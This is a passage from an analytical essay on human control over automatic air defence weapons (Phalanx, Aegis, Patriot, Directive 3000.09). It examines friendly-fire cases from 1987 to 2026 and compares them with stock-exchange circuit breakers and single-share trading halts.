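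Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and the radar picture more ambiguous. Hawley's early research supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The engagement software was "brittle", meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley considers such engagements too complex and quick for a person to take part in each step. By the 2003 Iraq war, batteries could run an automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

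Ballistic missiles are also easier to recognise. They follow a steep, fast path that few aircraft could fly, and a computer can work out from the path roughly where they will land. It is much harder to tell from an aircraft's path whose it is, so a crew may need a reply to an identification request, the track's history or a report from a radar plane. The crew usually has more time for these checks with an aircraft. The case for automatic fire is therefore much stronger against ballistic missiles, although radar interference can produce a false missile track.

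Officers sometimes have time to approve a shot at a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) estimated 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for an officer to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The Iraqi missiles in the study took three to seven minutes to arrive, so an officer who is warned early can approve a shot at a single missile. But if eight missiles arrive together and the officer spends 30 seconds on each, the checks alone take four minutes, which is the entire flight time of some of those missiles.

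Getting consent from a more distant authority takes even longer. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive before a controller can authorise a shot, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat.

### What people decide beforehand

With all three systems, the most important human decision comes before the crew sees a target. The US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) argues that people control a weapon mainly by setting its parameters, restricting where it operates and choosing when to activate it. On this view, asking whether a person approves each shot puts too much weight on the final seconds before firing.

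A change of mode can also be seen as a change in the crew's estimate of p, the chance that a flagged track is hostile. On a quiet day near a busy airport, a fast track heading for the ship is very unlikely to be an attack, and a wrong shot could kill hundreds of people. During a missile raid, most such tracks are hostile. The radar data might be similar in both cases, but the captain also has intelligence reports and orders, and knows what happened an hour ago. Switching on the saturation rules lets the system use that information in time.

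The three systems give crews very different amounts of control over the firing rules. An Aegis captain can approve separate rules for aircraft and cruise missiles in a particular sea. Patriot's designers wrote its rules years before crews used them, and Hawley complains that its automatic mode is mostly all-or-none and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Scharre argues that Aegis automation reflects the captain's intentions, while Patriot automation reflects those of its designers and testers.

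Permission given in advance becomes less reliable as it covers more space and time. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives two examples from outside air defence. CAPTOR was a mine on the deep sea floor that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS was a flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong target would grow with the area and length of the search.

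Crews can test their assumptions by running the rules with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do. But Scharre notes that this shows only how the rules respond to peacetime traffic. Crews can't test the rules against wartime traffic until a war begins.

### When the veto is real

A person supervising an automatic weapon can, in principle, veto any shot, but the veto matters only if they have time to learn something the computer hasn't taken into account and act on it. With 16 seconds, a Phalanx operator might recognise a friendly jet that the crew was expecting, but probably couldn't radio an unknown aircraft and wait for an answer. With several minutes, a Patriot crew could query the aircraft, check its track history and ask other units.

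Crews can still intervene after launch if the weapon is a guided missile. In the Aegis simulator, Galluch ordered his sailors to abort a missile that Auto-Special had just fired, and it disappeared from the radar within seconds. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. If an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target, the crew has 20 more seconds to discover a mistake. Phalanx crews don't get this extra time, because Phalanx fires bullets, which can't be aborted in flight.

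Besides time, a supervisor needs a basis for doubting the machine. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Officials told him that their systems met the requirement for "positive human control", but this could mean little more than having someone at the console. Deveraux reports a similar criticism by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare some human-machine teams to a minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body. In their view, the human already follows the machine's lead in automatic defence.

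Montgomery, by contrast, thinks the Navy relies too heavily on human approval, given how little time supersonic missiles leave. Her paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose launch key is off when a salvo of missiles arrives at three times the speed of sound. The crew has less than 5 seconds left when the general alarm sounds, and the ship is lost.

The scenario shows the harm a late decision could do, but not how often a ship on patrol would face such an attack. Aegis operators told Montgomery that they didn't trust the system enough to let it fire unaided. They found it hard to predict how the rules would interact, and coastlines and weather can make radar show objects that don't exist. Both are good reasons to be cautious in peacetime. Scharre saw an officer turn the key back to red straight after each launch, and he credits this kind of discipline with preventing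 a repeat of 1988, when an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner.

I would put the disagreement down to different base rates, as Montgomery and Scharre are mostly worried about different situations.

### Too many targets

Air defences struggled with large numbers of attackers well before missiles became this fast. According to Work, the automation of American air defence began as a response to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of nuclear bombers. He describes the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators.

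Drones have made the number of incoming targets matter even more. Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 Russian drones and decoys, along with 13 missiles, in a single night in September 2025. Many attack drones are slow. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than eight minutes to cover the 25 kilometres that the faster missile above covers in 25 seconds, so an officer has plenty of time to consider a single drone. But if 60 arrive together and the officer spends 30 seconds on each, the officer can check only 16 in that time, and the other 44 get through without anyone deciding whether to fire at them.

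More officers would help if they could divide the tracks without firing twice at some and ignoring others. Alternatively, one officer could approve a whole group, such as every slow, low track coming from the east in the next ten minutes. This is in effect a temporary rule authorised in advance. It takes much less work than separate approvals, but the officer may miss a friendly drone returning along the same route.

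Deveraux imagines a defence built this way, in which small autonomous drones surround a military unit and protect it by flying into enemy drones. The commander would specify when an operator could activate them, based on the time, the enemy situation or the phase of the operation, and other orders would limit where they could fly and attack. The operator would normally supervise them on a tablet, but if the unit came under attack, the commander could release the operator to join the fight. The drones would then have the least supervision when the situation was most confused, so control over them would depend heavily on the limits set beforehand.

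In a large raid, an officer loses the ability to veto single shots before losing the ability to stop the whole system. An Aegis officer facing 40 tracks can't examine each one but can still stop all firing by turning the key to red. Stopping would also leave the ship open to the real missiles, so an officer who suspects one mistake among the 40 will usually have good reason to let the system continue.

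### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has set out US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. As of March 2026, its most recent update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

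The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Work explains that it doesn't require anyone to approve or supervise each engagement, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the common belief that a human must approve each shot a myth.

The 2023 text exempts some defensive weapons from this special review. They must select objects, not people, as targets and defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise them and be able to stop an engagement. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A Phalanx gun on a destroyer is a clear example of an exempt weapon, while a weapon like LOCAAS would need the review because it hunts for targets over a wide area.

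The directive doesn't specify how many seconds an operator must have, so a weapon could qualify as supervised even if its operator had almost no chance to intervene when it fires at the fastest missiles. The weapon must still finish its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. It must also undergo realistic testing, although Paul Scharre noted in an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS (2023), a security think tank, that the required standard had softened. Tests now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, where the earlier text said "ensure". The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't govern automatic defences on computer networks.

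CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum's aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if an update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

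The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The exemption for defensive weapons depends on what counts as supervision, so a looser definition could widen the exemption even if the clause stayed the same. In November, the defence secretary also issued guidance on counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the guidance as an attempt to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. Faster purchases would give crews more weapons against large raids, but crews would still need rules for when those weapons may fire.

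## What has gone wrong in air defence, with and without automatic fire?

Within two weeks during the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. A person probably launched the missile in the first incident, though all three are usually cited as examples of what can go wrong with a weapon that fires by itself. Ships' captains and fighter pilots have made very similar mistakes without any automatic fire.

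### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew on the ground shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew queried the track for a friendly code, got no answer, and launched.

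The computer identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, based on the many types in use around the world, and an aircraft descending towards its base happened to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Two identification codes could have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's equipment for sending an encrypted code had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

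The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The American investigation found no negligence. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed equipment, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also counted the criteria, the rules and the training among the causes.

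Sources differ on whether the Patriot battery was in automatic mode. Flight International (2004) reported that it was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment was missing. This may not mean automatic fire, since the British summary uses "autonomous" to mean cut off from headquarters. However, Hawley suggests that batteries were generally using automatic mode at the time, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic".

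Those describe Patriot operations as a whole. The British inquiry examined this shot and had statements from American witnesses. Its summary says that the crew launched the missile and discusses what would have happened if they had delayed. Most likely, then, a person fired because the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile.

### The F-16 that fired first

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile that disabled the battery but injured no one. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

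Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot had done the right thing. He also said that in Patriot's automatic mode the radar may lock on to a target without any action by an operator, so the lock doesn't show that anyone in the battery had decided to fire. Neither account gives the battery's mode or how much time the pilot had.

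A radar lock can be the last warning before a launch, so a pilot who stops to investigate may not survive. Here the pilot decided alone and misidentified the battery, but may still have made the best choice available if the battery was about to fire on a friendly aircraft, which would have been a worse mistake.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

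About ten days after the Tornado shootdown, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

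As the interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it began searching with its own sensor, found a Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and the Defense Science Board both give a simpler account, in which the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile. If Hawley's later, more detailed account is right, the crew never misjudged the F/A-18, because the track on their screens was of something that didn't exist.

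This is the clearest case of automatic fire among the three, although a human order triggered it. An order that would only have prepared Patriot to fire in one mode made it fire in the other. A hold protects only to the extent that the person releasing it understands what the release will do. If Patriot had required a separate command to fire, the director's order would have been harmless.

Hawley doesn't say how long the director had before the launch. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley attributed the board's conclusion to hindsight bias and considered the reprimand unwarranted.

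### Why the crews trusted Patriot

American Patriot units had 11 engagements during the war, firing at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory gives the friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, who had asked for the study, described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

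Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers didn't fully correct this in software upgrades, and crew training didn't include the warnings. Crews believed the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Their trust came largely from Patriot's apparent success in 1991. The Army first said that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Iraqi Scuds they targeted. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Army later reduced this to 24 destroyed warheads, and that a congressional study found good evidence for four at most. A crew that asked how often the system had been right would have been misled.

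After 1991, the Army also cut training and used less experienced crews. Its board of inquiry into the 2003 accidents criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley found that inexperienced people often held key posts in the batteries and the battalion control centres. He puts little of the blame on them, because they largely did what their training and commanders encouraged.

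The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. Encrypted identification performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The different air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over engagements, fixing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

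The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

### What the 18% figure measures

The 18% is the share of Patriot's shots that were wrong, not its false positive rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns were roughly one per 20,000 flights. Each flight might pass several batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The false positive rate per observation may have been one in a million or lower.

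The base rate explains the gap, since there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, with everything else unchanged, two of 902 shots would have been wrong. That is about 0.2%, and the same equipment and crews would have had a record that looked excellent.

Eleven engagements are also very few. Treating them as independent gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the true share of wrong shots. The real uncertainty is larger because the engagements weren't independent, since the same training and the same faulty identification system affected many batteries.

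I think the 18% still matters. Someone deciding whether to let Patriot fire in that war needed to know how likely a shot was to be wrong, and the low rate per flight would not have reassured them much. But it would be a mistake to apply the 18% to another war with a different mix of aircraft and missiles.

### The restrictions that followed

The first restriction put launchers on standby but left the automatic mode switched on, and it failed within days. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles during the war. By luck, no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so nobody found out how many would have got through while a battery waited for permission.

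The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But more human control had not made the crews reliable. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Mistakes by captains and pilots

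On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but the captain made the decision to fire. According to American Homefront Project (2025), the people watching the display thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack the ship. The Navy's inquiry found that the airliner was climbing and that Aegis had recorded this correctly. The captain had a little under four minutes to decide while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

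In this case the computer had the right altitude and the crew got it wrong. The captain might have noticed the mistake by looking at the readings for a few more seconds. But the crew already expected an attack, so extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check that belief.

USS Gettysburg made a comparable mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024, though TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out that it had a far more advanced version of Aegis and better sensors. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Two American F/A-18s were returning to the carrier when Gettysburg mistook them for anti-ship missiles and fired at both.

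The first crew ejected before the missile hit. The second crew considered ejecting but waited, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) uses the Navy's investigation to describe what the ships' crews knew. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track previously identified as a missile. Yet the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the strike group's operations, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

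Much of Gettysburg's information was bad. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The identification system had failed repeatedly, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch didn't know that it wasn't working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Observers aboard Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so anything flying fast towards the carrier must have looked like a missile to the crew.

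The investigation nevertheless found that the captain had enough information to avoid the mistake. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigation called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew's overreliance on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), also cites too little joint training and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

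The Tornado and the two F/A-18s of 2024 were all on their way home. Like an attacking missile, a returning aircraft flies towards the bases and ships that air defences protect, often while descending. This is probably why the Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors, which give air defence crews a reason to doubt that an aircraft is hostile even if its transponder isn't working.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

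On 1 March 2026, Washington time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". That wording suggested a ground-based system such as Patriot, but the Wall Street Journal soon reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three.

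Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined an apparently genuine video of the fighter close to one of the F-15Es. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch could explain one loss but not three. Ground controllers may have directed the fighter's pilot to the wrong aircraft, and he may have seen what he expected to see. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before, and that both types of aircraft carry identification equipment.

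CENTCOM opened an investigation but has not publicly explained the cause. In June, three Iranian pilots said on state television that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported their claim and described the single-fighter account as still uncorroborated. If that account is correct, one pilot made the same mistake three times while close enough to see the aircraft.

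In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s had a good view of two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq but misidentified them and shot them down, killing 26 people. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is unclear whether a weapon hit the jet. CENTCOM has not said what the other aircraft's crew saw or how it chose its target.

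### When the automatic defence stayed off

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Stark had a Phalanx gun, but its crew had left it on standby, so it didn't fire.

The crew knew about the jet and tried to contact it. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf without attacking American ships, so the crew could reasonably think the jet was harmless. They realised their mistake when a lookout saw a missile seconds before impact, too late for anyone to consider the evidence and approve a shot.

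Automatic fire might have saved the ship, although the missiles may have approached from outside the gun's field of fire. But leaving Phalanx in automatic mode throughout the patrol would have endangered friendly aircraft every day, since the gun doesn't check for a friendly code. Judging the crew's choice would require knowing how many friendly aircraft flew fast towards the ship on days without an attack. A middle option was to switch the gun on when the Iraqi jet turned towards the ship, but that depended on somebody becoming suspicious in time.

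### Does a human in the loop prevent these errors?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each shot before the weapon fires. The cases differ in whether anyone gave that approval and in what the person believed.

| Case | Who decided to fire | What was wrong | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Nobody fired | The crew thought an attacker was harmless | Only if they had become suspicious earlier |
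| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | The crew thought a climbing airliner was a descending fighter | Yes, if someone had checked the altitude |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Fighter pilots | They misidentified the helicopters by eye | Perhaps, with a radio check |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably the Patriot crew | Broad criteria, no friendly code, poor communications | Probably |
| F-16, 2003 | The pilot | The pilot took a friendly radar for an enemy one | Unclear, and waiting was dangerous |
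| F/A-18, 2003 | The computer, after a human order | A false track, and confusion about the mode | Probably, if someone had checked the mode |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Failed identification, and a belief that friendly aircraft had landed | Yes, if the crew had checked with the carrier |
| F-15Es, 2026 | A Kuwaiti pilot, according to press reports | Unknown | Unknown |

Human consent does not reliably prevent such errors. Vincennes and Gettysburg are counterexamples, and the Tornado probably is too. Consent may well make errors less likely, but that depends on whether the person knows something that the computer doesn't.

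Suppose a computer wrongly classifies 100 friendly aircraft as missiles over many years. An officer with a working link to headquarters recognises 90 of them as friendly and approves firing on the other 10. Another officer, who sees only the computer's label, recognises five and approves firing on 95. Both systems have a human in the loop, because the officer must approve every shot. The numbers are invented, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was much closer to the second officer's position.

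More time, too, helps only if it brings new information, such as a change in the track's course or an answer from headquarters. After Gettysburg's first launch, new information came in a radio call from the people it was shooting at, but almost five minutes then passed without an order to cease fire. So the strike group also needed someone ready to act on the call.

Some critics of Patriot's automation want a more capable human in the loop, with better displays and harder training, and the Defense Science Board took roughly this view. Hawley agrees about the training but is more pessimistic about what it can achieve. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, yet he still supports near-autonomous fire against large ballistic missile attacks. The cases above support his pessimism about supervision, but only the Stark case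 offers evidence about the harm of waiting for a person.

### Why counting accidents isn't enough

People made most of the wrong decisions to fire in the table, but that doesn't show they are more dangerous than automatic weapons, because crews use manual modes far more. Suppose crews spend 99% of their hours in manual modes and 1% in automatic, and have five accidents in manual modes and one in automatic. The automatic mode then has about 20 times as many accidents per hour. Even this comparison would be unfair to the automatic mode, because crews tend to switch it on when attacks are likely and the sky is confusing.

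The public record also omits most decisions that went well. If an officer correctly refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft, the aircraft lands and there is usually no inquiry. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 that night but didn't fire at it, and the public learned of this only because the ship had hit another one. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but they don't amount to a count.

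Comparing the modes requires knowing how many friendly and hostile tracks crews faced in each, how often they fired at the friendly ones, and how often they let the hostile ones through. Exercises can supply these figures because the organisers know what every track is. Exercises can also reveal faults before a war. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and the money to fix it.

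## What do automatic trading halts and order limits show?

Unlike an air defence crew, an exchange can pause trading for a few minutes while people think. American exchanges do this automatically, with one rule for the whole stock market and another for individual stocks. Brokers also check individual orders before they reach an exchange.

### How the halts work

Market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% triggers a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only before 3.25 pm. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, the three levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

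The rule for single shares is "limit up-limit down". *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor page from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describes it as a way to prevent large, sudden price moves. The rule bars trades outside a price band around the share's average trade price over the previous five minutes.

According to the exchanges that run the rule (LULD Plan Operating Committee, *Annual Report for 2025*, 2026), the band is 5% either side of the reference price for shares of large companies and heavily traded funds, 10% for most others, and wider for shares priced at $3 or less. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%.

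The committee's example is a large company's share with a reference price of $25.00, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose a fund sells heavily and the lowest asking price drops to $23.75. The share then enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. During that time, people can trade only at $23.75 or above. If someone buys all the shares on offer at $23.75, or the sellers cancel their orders, the limit state ends and trading continues.

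If the offer is still there after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on every exchange for five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then reopens it with an auction, which collects orders and sets the single price at which the most shares can be traded. For example, sellers might want to sell 30,000 shares at any price, while buyers want 10,000 at up to $24.50, another 15,000 at up to $24.20 and another 20,000 at up to $24.00. Only 25,000 shares would sell at $24.20, but all 30,000 would sell at $24.00, so the share reopens at $24.00 with a new band from $22.80 to $25.20.

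The halt stops everyone from trading the share for five minutes so that people can judge for themselves why the price dropped. If the company's main factory burned down, buyers will lower their bids during the pause and the share will reopen at a lower price. If a trading program went wrong, its owner has time to switch it off, and other traders have time to notice that the share is cheap. The exchange does not judge whether the fund made a mistake, so the rule works without an estimate of p, the chance that an action is harmful.

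In 2025, there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about 89% of limit states ended within 15 seconds without becoming a pause. Pauses averaged 43 a day across roughly 10,800 shares and funds. In a 2026 letter proposing a change to the LULD Plan, the exchanges said they believed the rule had reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades. The annual counts aren't enough to test that belief, because they don't separate pauses that stopped an error from pauses that delayed a justified fall.

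### Five seconds in May 2010

According to the broker TD Ameritrade, the single-share rule is a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 9% in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly reported later that year that an investment firm had started a program that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and traders use them to bet on the whole index. Buyers withdrew as the price fell, until buy orders were worth less than 1% of their value that morning.

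At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange found that the next trades could set off a chain of further sales, and it paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause was too short for people to confer, but long enough for trading programs to submit new buy orders and for sellers to stop accepting any price they could get.

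The pause covered only the futures contract. Individual shares continued to trade, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds because the prices were at least 60% away from those just before the crash. Cancelling trades afterwards was slow and rather arbitrary, since a purchase at 59% below the earlier price still stood.

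The five-second pause may have ended the crash, since the timing fits, but a single case with no comparison can't establish that. The futures price might have recovered anyway once it was low enough to attract buyers.

### Over a thousand halts in one morning

The single-share rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asian markets. The SEC counted 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 in other shares, according to the InvestmentNews article *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) estimates that an ordinary day at the time had about 29 halts. The rule therefore triggered more than 40 times as often as usual.

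Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares, and investors can buy and sell the fund like a share. Market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, a market maker can make a small profit by buying the fund and selling the shares in the basket, which pushes the two prices back together. To do this, it needs to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them.

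That morning, it often couldn't do either. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces an SEC staff research note on the conditions. The New York Stock Exchange opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35, five minutes after the official start, it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For exchange-traded products, the quantity of shares on order near the current price was more than 90% lower than usual, while trading volume was several times higher.

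In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined which funds paused. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, perhaps because investors rushing to get out of American shares sold those funds first. A fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict whether it would pause.

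The halts then made funds harder to price. When trading in shares that a fund held was paused, the fund's market makers had no current price for those shares, so they tended to offer less for the fund or stay away. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, said market makers often stayed out of the auctions that reopened trading. A fund that reopened with few buyers could drop to the bottom of its new price band almost at once and pause again. The 327 products averaged more than three halts each.

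The rules also slowed the recovery because price bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day. A heavily traded fund could fall in steps of up to 10% before 9.45, but afterwards could rise only in steps of up to 5%. A fund worth $100 could drop to $70 in four steps but would need eight to return. If every upward step required a five-minute pause, the recovery would take 40 minutes, and sellers would receive less than the fund was worth throughout. In practice, the reference price could also rise without a pause, but limits on reopening prices in some auctions slowed the recovery further.

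The market-wide breaker had a 7% threshold, but it never triggered, although the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8%. The official index fell only 5.2% because its calculation still used Friday's closing prices for every New York share that hadn't opened. Even a simple threshold like this one depends on an up-to-date index.

Explanations of what went wrong that day differ. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a comment from the fund industry's trade association, argues that the halts themselves worked and that the problem was reopening. Exchanges set the first price after a halt in different ways, and some sent waiting orders back to brokers while others kept them. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts more blame on the trading rules and the way markets opened. Both explanations fit the evidence, since a halt doesn't achieve much if trading can't resume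 at a sensible price.

NYSE's own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity*, proposed extending trading halts when buy and sell orders hadn't balanced and using the same reopening procedure on every exchange. The exchanges have since adopted common reopening rules along these lines and stopped doubling the width of price bands at the open.

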